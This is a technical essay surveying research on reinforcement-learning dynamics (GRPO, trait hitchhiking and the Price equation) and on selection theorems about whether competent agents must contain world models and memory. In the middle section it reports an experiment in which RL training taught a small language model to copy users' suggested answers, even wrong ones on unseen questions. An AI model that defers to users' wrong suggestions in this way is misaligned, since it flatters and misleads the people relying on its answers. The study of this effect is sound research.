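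Under the plain gradient, the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities keeps growing. Both answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the more common one's logit rises at 0.15 and the other's at 0.10. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that this always happens between two equally good options, provided some other option is worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same for an idealized form of GRPO, in which the correct answer that starts out most common eventually takes all of the probability. Among the wrong answers, the most common ones shrink fastest. Features that accompany the most common correct answer, such as its style or reasoning, can therefore become dominant without earning any extra reward.

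Sampling strengthens the effect. If GRPO draws eight answers to a question, an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of such groups. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that likelier correct answers get larger expected updates under GRPO. When a correct answer goes unsampled, its probability falls as the others rise. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained a small two-layer network with GRPO for 200 steps and found that it mainly reinforced solutions that were already likely. On harder versions of the task, the chance of finding a solution within 32 attempts fell during training. A bonus for unlikely correct solutions evened out the reinforcement and raised that chance again. This bias could help explain why GRPO often improved a language model's first attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding within 16 or 32 attempts, as Ba and colleagues found.

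Rad and colleagues compare the randomness in which answers are sampled to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. The random part of an update shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per question, so going from eight answers to 32 halves it. They also show that adding a penalty for moving away from the current policy turns their GRPO equation into the replicator equation. Many training runs instead penalize moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and the proof does not cover that penalty.

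GRPO also departs from plain selection by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With large groups, this multiplies the gradient by 2 for a problem the model solves half the time, and by about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. The rescaling changes only the length of the expected step on a single problem. But *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an update combines many problems, the rescaling can turn it in a different direction from the gradient of average reward.

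The reward also doesn't have to match success at the task. Rad and colleagues consider a checker that makes mistakes. If it passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, training still moves towards correct programs, but more slowly. If it passes wrong programs more often than correct ones, training moves towards wrong programs. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python under various amounts of artificial noise, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell in line with this rule.

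### Traits that spread without being the target

So far, the actions have differed only in how well they work. Real outputs have many other properties. Because reinforcement learning usually scores an output as a whole, it can reinforce these properties along with whatever made the output succeed, as could happen with a worse surcharge in the taxi program. The same thing happens in breeding. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails.

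Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970. Let s be the amount of a trait in an output, such as 1 if the output contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's outputs. Let ω be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and let Δs be any change in the trait score of that same output. With E for the average over the old model's outputs, the trait level changes by

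ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]
  = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]
  = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The last line follows because the new probabilities add up to 1, so ω averages 1. Soubki and colleagues call the first term, the covariance, selection. It is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the outputs' own scores. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, since an answer that contains a list still contains one after the update.

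Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability. Two are correct and contain a list. The other two are wrong, and only one of them contains a list. An update raises each correct answer from 25% to 30% and lowers each wrong one to 20%, so ω is 1.2 for the correct answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones. The average of ωs is (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.8 and the average of s was 0.75, so the covariance is 0.05. The share of answers with lists rises from 75% to 80%, although the reward did not depend on lists.

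Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and they apply the term to untargeted traits that training suppresses as well as those it amplifies. It can also happen to single steps within a long task. *Gradient Coupling* points out that if a flawed action appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, it will have a positive expected advantage, and GRPO may keep reinforcing it.

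In a controlled test, Soubki and colleagues trained a table of probabilities with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality, drawn at random, which alone determined its chance of earning a reward. They also gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common among either high-quality or low-quality actions, depending on the setting. All 16 actions started equally likely, and training ran for 2,000 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts and eight sampled actions per prompt. The trait became more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality, although the rewards were the same in every setting.

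The effect can be large. If half of all actions have the trait, and the trait's correlation with quality is 0.5 on the scale used to construct the trait, a policy that always chose the best of its 16 actions would choose one with the trait about 84% of the time.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. In five versions of the training, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no suggestions. The reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the user. Each version ran three times, with 100 updates per run. Each update used 16 new questions and eight responses per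 question.

Soubki and colleagues measured how much the model deferred to users on a separate set of 512 questions. Each question had two versions, in which the user suggested different wrong options. The score is how often the model chose the first wrong option when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the user suggested the other. It is 0 if suggestions have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

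Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and no-suggestion versions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect at the end of training. Soubki and colleagues also used the Price equation to estimate the change, sampling responses from each saved model and calculating how the next update altered their probabilities. In every version, the average estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change.

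The dividing line makes sense if the model can't do the sums reliably. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion raises expected reward only if suggestions are right more often than that. Following the user was therefore itself a way to get reward during training, unlike the trait in the table, which had no effect on reward. The fox's floppy ears are more like that trait.

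The outcome was also far from optimal. When suggestions are right half the time, a model that copies nearly all of them gets about half the reward it would earn by doing the arithmetic correctly. As in the coding example, training reinforced a behaviour that was easy to find and better than the starting point, though a much better one existed.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters on school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. At the start, five features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so that a given output's scores on these features couldn't change and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those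 associated with wrong answers less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. The predicted and measured changes from one update to the next had a correlation of 0.98.

### Why a good fit is not evidence of selection

The Price equation would fit any update, so its close match to these results gives little evidence about whether training works by selection. The derivation doesn't use reward. If an engineer added random noise to the parameters, or trained the model to give wrong answers, ω would still be the ratio of new to old probabilities and the covariance would still equal the change in a fixed trait. In the table, Soubki and colleagues could calculate every term exactly, and the two sides agreed to numerical precision, as they had to. With language models, the small gaps come from sampling a limited number of responses.

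The biologist Steven Frank uses the Price equation to compare many learning algorithms in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). He calls the equation's forms notational descriptions of change, which assume nothing about what the values are or how they change. Soubki and colleagues likewise present the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened, since calculating ω requires the updated model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common.

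Evolutionary models add the assumption that a type's ω is its own fitness divided by the population's average fitness, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) sets out. With this assumption, the covariance shows whether types with the trait reproduce more. Even then, average fitness is certain to rise only if mutations are very rare. In a network, an output's ω is not guaranteed to depend on the reward for that output.

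Usually it depends on much else, because a network has no separate logit for each output. Sampling an output j with advantage A(j) moves the shared parameters, and for a small step this changes the log probability of any other output i by about

η · A(j) · [∇log π(i) · ∇log π(j)]

The term in brackets, the overlap between the two outputs, measures how much the parameter changes that make j more likely also make i more likely. The total change in i is the sum over all outputs in the batch. Suppose i has an advantage of −0.2 and an overlap of 1 with itself, and the batch also contains ten outputs that each have an advantage of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1 with i. The sum is −0.2 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, so i becomes more common even though its own reward was below average.

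An extreme case is the set of 512 test questions in the experiment with user suggestions. These questions were not used in training, and every suggestion in them was wrong. An answer that followed the suggestion would have received no reward, so selection among answers to these questions would have removed it. Training instead made such answers nearly universal, because they share parameters with the rewarded habit of agreeing with users. In the Price equation, this appears as a large positive selection term.

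The Price equation can be read causally. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes work that does so by asking what would have happened if someone had intervened to change one factor. Soubki and colleagues intervened in this way when they varied the accuracy of the suggestions between matching runs with the same questions, options and order. The result is good evidence that accurate suggestions caused the model to defer to users, but that evidence comes from the experiment's design and would be just as strong without the Price equation.

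Someone who wants to apply a selection theorem could reply that training selected the strategy of following suggestions, rather than single answers. On this view, the strategy was selected because it earned more reward than guessing, and the wrong answers on the test questions came from using it in a new setting. Barzdukas and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can act this way. Suppose a model mixes several fixed strategies, using strategy i with probability wᵢ, and strategy i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training tasks. The model's average reward is then Σwᵢrᵢ, the same formula as for a table of actions, so the equations above apply with strategies in place of actions.

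They built such a mixture into Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on responses from two characters. Alice correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each character begins by giving a name, so the researchers could see which strategy was active. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, even on questions labeled B, and its accuracy on those fell from 40% to zero. In a larger version with 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of six labels, training on three labels selected the one character that answered all three.

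These results support treating reinforcement learning as selection among strategies, but the researchers had built the strategies into the model and trained it to keep each one intact. In one variant, the strategies were two characters, one reasoning in English and the other in Chinese. Training on questions with label B made the model always reason in Chinese on such questions. On questions with label A, it sometimes went back to English, and it occasionally gave a correct answer where the Chinese-reasoning character would have refused.

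## How success across many tasks forces internal structure

Some newer selection theorems assume nothing about the process that produced the agent. They show that any agent with low regret across a certain family of tasks must hold certain information about its environment, whether it is a trained network, an animal or a hand-written program. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write that their result holds for an agent "regardless of the details of its training and architecture". Whether these theorems apply to a network trained by gradient descent therefore depends on whether its regret is low, and on which tasks, rather than on how gradient descent differs from selection on outcomes.

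### The good regulator theorem

The best-known ancestor of these results is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome never varies and grows as it becomes less predictable. They proved that, among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

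To prove the theorem, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall, so the best regulator never mixes outcomes within a state. It might choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but that adds complexity without lowering the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes one fixed action in each state, and Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as a model.

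A constant policy also passes this test. If a room is so well insulated that a heater left on low keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator does the same thing in every state. A constant is still a function of the state, so the heater counts as a model of the weather. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), adds that in the proof the regulator is given the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer it.

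In Wentworth's repair, the regulator first receives data and stores a summary, and only later learns which of many games it has to play. Suppose that any two different beliefs about the system call for different moves in at least one game. A regulator that plays every game optimally and stores as little as possible must then store the equivalent of the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given the data. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee optimal play or minimal storage, but the later theorems keep the central idea that an agent has to know more when it could face many different tasks.

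### Causal models from changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the goal fixed and vary the environment. The agent is told what has changed and must choose well without further training. If its regret is small under a large enough set of changes, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts the effects of interventions.

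Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. Suppose the treatment causes a hidden complication in 80% of patients. The doctor can prescribe a drug that is right for patients with the complication and wrong for everyone else, and a mistake is equally bad for either group. On each ward, a share q of the patients had the treatment, and the rest had a different one that rules out the complication. The doctor knows q but not which patients had which treatment.

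The chance that a patient has the complication is 0.8q, so the doctor should start prescribing once q passes 62.5%. An observer who sees only the prescriptions on many different wards can find this switching point and use it to calculate how often the treatment causes the complication (0.5/0.625 = 0.8).

A small amount of regret makes the estimate less precise. If a right choice scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the doctor's regret on any ward is at most 0.04, the switch can come anywhere between 60% and 65%, which puts the estimate between 0.77 and 0.83. Halving the regret roughly halves the width of the range.

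Richens and Everitt's proof does this for every variable that influences the result, working back from effects to causes. It holds for almost all environments. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, although some weak causal links may be lost. The proof assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and that its decision does not influence the result by changing other parts of the environment. The second assumption excludes most agents that act over many steps, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can do without it.

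The theorem can also show that training will fail. Data on how often a disease and a symptom occur together generally don't show which one causes the other. We could work out the cause from a network that did well under all changes to both, so no training method can produce such a network from these data without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt therefore warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that training on a simple reward will produce one.

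### World models from many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and an action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and receives its goal as an input. A world model here is a table that approximates all the transition probabilities.

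A single goal can't force an agent to have the whole table. With 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state, so such a policy can carry at most about 46 bits of information about the environment, while the table has 1,900 independent entries. The theorem therefore uses many goals, some with many steps.

It assumes that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines each transition probability with an error of at most

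√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time. So an agent must have a fairly accurate model if it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent on every goal of up to 101 steps.

Success at goals that must be reached in a single step does not force an agent to model its environment. To choose the action most likely to lead to the next room, for example, the agent needs to know which action is best, but not how often it works. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such goals implies no limits on the transition probabilities.

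The theorem requires a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random, and success on every goal. In their own experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these agents. The tables the researchers extracted still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals with an average regret of 0.04.

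*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies and to environments the agent only partly observes. Nayebi also allows random policies, and replaces the requirement on every goal with a requirement on average regret, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

### Nayebi's betting argument

The proof turns each transition probability into a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its task is to push the door n times, going back to it after each push. With its first action, it must bet either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. There is a separate task for each k from 0 to n, and the robot succeeds if it completes the pushes and its bet is correct.

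The table shows some of the tasks for ten pushes. The last column is the normalized regret of a robot that always makes the worse bet.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Better bet | Regret of the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | More than 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 15% | More than 5 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 35% | More than 6 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 62% | At most 7 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 85% | At most 8 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 97% | At most 9 | 0.97 |

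**Regret limits wrong bets.** Let the better bet win with probability ½ + m, so the worse one wins with probability ½ − m. If the robot makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of success is ½ + m − 2mw. Its normalized regret is therefore

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better bet wins 75% of the time and the robot makes the worse one 30% of the time, it succeeds 60% of the time and its regret is 0.2. A robot that also fails to complete its pushes has more regret for the same w, so low regret still implies few wrong bets, unless the two bets are almost equally likely to win and the wrong choice adds almost no regret.

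**An observer can estimate the probability from the bets.** A robot with no regret bets on "more than k" for k = 0 to 6 and on "at most k" for k = 7 and above. It therefore makes seven "more than" bets, which equals the median number of openings. Subtracting 0.5 to allow for rounding and dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.65, near the true 0.7. With 1,000 pushes, the same calculation gives 0.6995. If the robot chooses at random, the observer adds up its probabilities of betting on "more than k". A wrong bet on one task changes this total by at most 1, and the estimate by at most 1/n, where n is the number of pushes.

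**Adding up the errors.** Nayebi picks a margin γ between 0 and ½ and separates the tasks into those where the better bet wins with a probability of at least ½ + γ and those closer to even. On the close ones, the proof allows the robot to be wrong every time. There are few of them, because the number of openings rarely falls far from its average: at most about 2t√(nP(1 − P)), which is never more than t√n. On the clearer tasks, the probability of a wrong bet is at most the regret divided by c. Averaged over all transitions and all values of k, this gives

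average error ≤ t/√n + δ/c + a term of order 1/n

where δ is now the average regret, t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). For γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. The table leaves out the last term, which is about 0.04 for n = 100 and negligible for n = 10,000.

| Tries (n) | Average regret | t/√n | δ/c | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
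| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.300 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

### What the bound allows a half-trained agent

With 10,000 tries and a regret of 0.01, the agent's bets must contain an accurate table of the environment. The guarantee is almost useless at a regret of 0.2, because it allows an error of 0.32, which could make a door that opens half the time look like one that opens 18% or 82% of the time. Changing γ to 0.45 helps only a little, lowering the bound from 0.32 to about 0.25. Since c is always less than 1, the bound never falls below the regret.

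Longer tasks don't solve this either, because only the first term shrinks as n grows. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, an agent with a high failure rate must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Their agent has to reach its success rate on every goal, so it must know something about every transition. If only average regret is limited, an agent could know nothing about the doors in a fifth of a building and still keep its average regret below 0.2.

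Average regret can also be low because most of the tasks are easy. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. An agent could always bet on "at most k" and then wander at random until it has made its n attempts. For large n, it would bet wrong on only about 5% of the tasks, so its average regret would be about 0.05. An observer reading its bets would estimate every transition probability as 0, with an average error of 0.05. This is consistent with the theorem, even though the agent has learned nothing about its environment.

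Nayebi excludes such cases from the results on partly observed environments by requiring informative tests. Each of the two answers must be clearly right on some fixed share of the tests, so an agent can't do well by always giving the same answer. The tests must also depend on the structure in question. If no task depends on whether a door is red or blue, no theorem of this kind can show that the agent represents colour.

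To calculate the regret on these bets, a developer needs to know the best achievable score, which depends on the transition probabilities. The developer knows these probabilities in a simulator. Outside a simulator, anyone who could calculate the regret would already have the table of probabilities that the theorem implies is in the agent. The theorem is more useful for making predictions about agents that seem competent based on other evidence, and then it matters whether their training included similar tasks.

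### Why competent agents need memory

An agent that sees only part of its environment may have to remember what it saw earlier. Nayebi's tests for this case are yes-or-no bets on what the agent will observe if it takes a given series of actions. These bets reveal less than the series of bets on the door, because the best bet is the same whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting can leave the actual probabilities undetermined.

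More detailed bets solve the problem. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this choice for K evenly spaced chances. If the agent's regret is δ, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. With a regret of 0.2, the bound is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by ignoring the agent and guessing ½ every time.

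Simple bets are enough to show that the agent needs memory. Suppose the robot stands in front of a closed door. On some days it has seen a caretaker oil the hinges, and the door has a 75% chance of opening. On other days it has seen rain get into the frame, and the chance is 25%. The door looks the same either way. If the robot's internal state is also the same, it must bet on "opens" with the same probability q on both kinds of day.

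It then makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q after the oiling and q after the rain, which averages ½ whatever q is. Each wrong bet costs two thirds of the best possible score, so the average regret on these tests is at least a third. Nayebi's general result is

average regret ≥ (share of tests affected) × c/2

where the affected tests are those on which the agent merges two histories that need opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. If this happens on 30% of tests and γ is 0.25, the regret is at least 0.3 × 0.67/2 = 0.1. An agent with less regret than that must keep more of these histories apart. At a regret of 0.01, it can merge them on at most 3% of tests, but at 0.2 it can do so on up to 60%.

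The weight of each kind of task also matters. If half of all tests concern doors and the overall regret is 0.01, the agent can merge such histories on at most 6% of the door tests. If doors make up 1% of the tests, the same formula gives a limit of 300%, so the agent could merge them on every door test.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which version of an environment it is in. If two versions require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent must tend to reach that state with different memories in each version. Suppose a wrong action there lowers the total reward by 0.5, every nearly optimal agent reaches the state, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. An agent within 0.05 of the optimum in both versions can take the wrong action at most 10% of the time. Someone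 who saw only its memory could then tell two equally likely versions apart with at least 90% accuracy.

They also trained networks in a small maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one version of the maze, the up and down controls are swapped. An agent can learn this only by trying one of the controls at the fork. Each kind of agent trained for 5,000 episodes, in eight separate runs.

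Networks without memory reached the goal only 19% of the time, although picking an arm at random would have worked half the time. According to Yamin and colleagues, the updates conflicted because the same view of the fork required opposite actions in the two versions, so the networks often hesitated there or turned back. Networks that received the last few steps as input succeeded 88% of the time, and two kinds of recurrent network, which carry an internal state from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time.

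The researchers then tried to predict the version of the maze from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit this was impossible for every network, since the corridor gives no clue. No agent could meet the theorem's condition at that point, because the theorem compares the agent with a policy that suits the actual version from the start. When the networks with memory returned to the fork after trying an arm, the prediction was right at least 97% of the time. It stayed at chance for the networks without memory.

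The recurrent networks therefore stored which version of the maze they were in almost perfectly, while failing about a quarter of the time. Another recurrent network received the version as part of its input and still succeeded only 78% of the time. High regret isn't evidence that a network lacks this information, although it does remove the guarantee that the network has it.

### What an implicit world model amounts to

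Most of these proofs show only that an observer who can give the agent any task could calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. They don't show that the network contains a model that its other parts use, which is what the term "world model" suggests. The LessWrong post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* calls the term misleading for this reason. It compares the result with the coherence theorems, in which a utility function can describe an agent's bets without being represented anywhere inside the agent.

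The post also points out that the observer chooses the variables. An observer could ask a language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about eating habits and life expectancy, and recover a causal diagram in either set of terms. The network might represent the subject using different variables.

In a small environment, an agent could meet Nayebi's condition with a list of the right bet for every door and every k. The list contains the information in a world model, but an agent that can only look up bets couldn't use it to plan a route. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a model for some tasks could explain how agents succeed at tasks outside their training. That explanation requires the agent to be able to use the information in a new way, which the theorem doesn't show. They acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it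 to plan.

Richens and colleagues have an answer to the stronger objection that an observer can read a model into any behaviour. Their method recovers the environment's true transition probabilities, within a stated error, from any agent that meets the condition. Older theorems can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the environment.

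Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the observer part of the definition of a model. They prove that if an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. The theorem covers every successful regulator, including the heater left on low, because the beliefs may be trivial. The heater's only belief would be that the weather is within the range it can handle.

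Nayebi's memory theorem comes closer to a claim about what is inside the agent. It shows that the internal state the policy uses must differ between histories that require different bets. The theorem leaves open how the network encodes this difference and whether it represents anything as a probability.

Researchers can test whether a network uses such information by changing its internal activity and seeing whether its choices change to match. Richens and Everitt describe this kind of test on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity contained a representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions unlike any in its training data. The experiment shows that the network used a representation of the current state, but a world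 model in Richens and colleagues' sense must also predict what each action will lead to.

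## What a fixed training distribution leaves untested

A selection theorem requires low regret on its task family, but developers train a network to lower its average loss, or raise its average reward, on the training distribution. Even when training goes very well, the network can have high regret on some of the family's tasks, because the training distribution may give those tasks very little weight or leave them out.

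### How an average loss weighs rare situations

A network's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. It is an average over all the situations x in the training data:

excess loss = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Here p(x) is how often x occurs and e(x) is the excess loss when it does. The sticky door in the earlier example opens 75% of the time after oiling and 25% after rain. If both histories are equally common in a language model's training text, a model that ignores them and always gives "opens" a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693 on the outcome. A model that uses the history can reach 0.562, so the excess loss is 0.131.

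If one token in 10,000 shows whether the door opened, ignoring the history adds only 0.000013 to the average loss. But if half the tests in a task family are bets on this door, ignoring the history adds about 17 percentage points to the average regret.

Suppose a theorem's family gives each situation a weight q(x), and let C be the largest value of q(x)/p(x). Since e(x) is never negative,

Σ q(x) · e(x) ≤ C · Σ p(x) · e(x)

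For the door, C is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, and multiplying 0.000013 by 5,000 gives 0.065. Good predictions in training therefore carry over to the family if the family doesn't weight any situation much more heavily than training did. If the family includes a situation that never occurs in training, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Rare situations are often less of a problem than they seem, because one token in 10,000 is still a billion tokens in a corpus of ten trillion. The data just need to cover the right situations. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether it succeeds.

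Common tests of what a network has learned have the same weakness as the average loss. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its predicted move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

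### Different policies with the same score

Two policies that give the same outputs on every training input have the same training loss, however differently they behave on other inputs. Which one training produces then depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the path training takes.

Recorded data often leave out what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with a severe form of an illness and 100 with a mild form. A drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. The doctors give it to 90 of the patients with the severe form and 10 of those with the mild form, but the records don't include which form each patient had.

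In the records, 63.5% of the patients who took the drug recovered, against 85% of those who didn't. A network that learns these two rates has zero excess loss, because nobody could predict the records better from the same information. But a doctor who chooses treatments by its predictions will never prescribe the drug. Among new patients with the same mix of cases, 65% will recover, instead of the 77.5% who would have recovered with the drug, which is a normalized regret of 16%. Correcting this would take data from a trial that assigned the drug at random, not more records of the same kind.

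*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that learn regularities from observation and models that predict how an environment responds to actions.

A large text corpus is a much richer source than these records. It includes results of randomized trials and people's accounts of what they tried when a program crashed or an engine wouldn't start, and what happened next. Predicting such text well means doing many of the tasks it describes.

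A network can also learn from text how to find things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first experimented to discover which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When tested in settings where they could experiment themselves, the agents discovered and used causal links absent from the training data. Language models trained only to predict text could do something similar after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

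This result considerably weakens the argument from missing interventions, because a network that can run an experiment doesn't need that experiment's outcome in its training data. The network still needs training data that contain experiments, which the hospital's records do not, and a chance to experiment later. Training a network on its own actions can supply more such data. For example, *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) let language-model agents explore an environment freely and then trained them to predict the results of their actions, which improved their later performance.

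### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions to see what the networks would learn from a fixed dataset. They generated three sets of routes from records of taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street, and the third contained random walks. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them, and the networks learned to predict the next turn.

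Nearly all of the networks' top predictions were legal turns. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, only 66% of its routes were valid, and with 10% replaced, 6% were. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so training hadn't tested whether the network could recover from one.

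The network trained on random walks did much better, and 93% of its routes were valid even when detours replaced half of its turns. Still, when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or would need flyovers. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's internal activity and found that it had learned the map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. They also altered the activity so that it represented the taxi as being at a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the right turn for the new position in most trials.

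The network's mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's position. The signal for the current position became much weaker when a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, and signals for other intersections then interfered with it. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the states in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

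The networks trained on the other two kinds of route mostly lack the map. In the last column of the table, each turn had a 75% chance of being a forced detour until the taxi had just enough moves left to reach its destination.

| Training routes | Intersections identifiable from internal activity | Rides without an illegal turn | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0% |
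| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The amount of data probably explains only a small part of this. The altered shortest paths contained 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the plain ones, and were used to train a larger network, yet the share of identifiable intersections hardly rose. The random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens, but they also put taxis in many positions that no sensible route would pass through. Architecture also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on this task from making the network deeper.

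### Orbits with and without forces

A network can also predict its data almost perfectly using a different theory from the one that generated them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

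They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, and didn't depend on distance. When they instead trained a predictor on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

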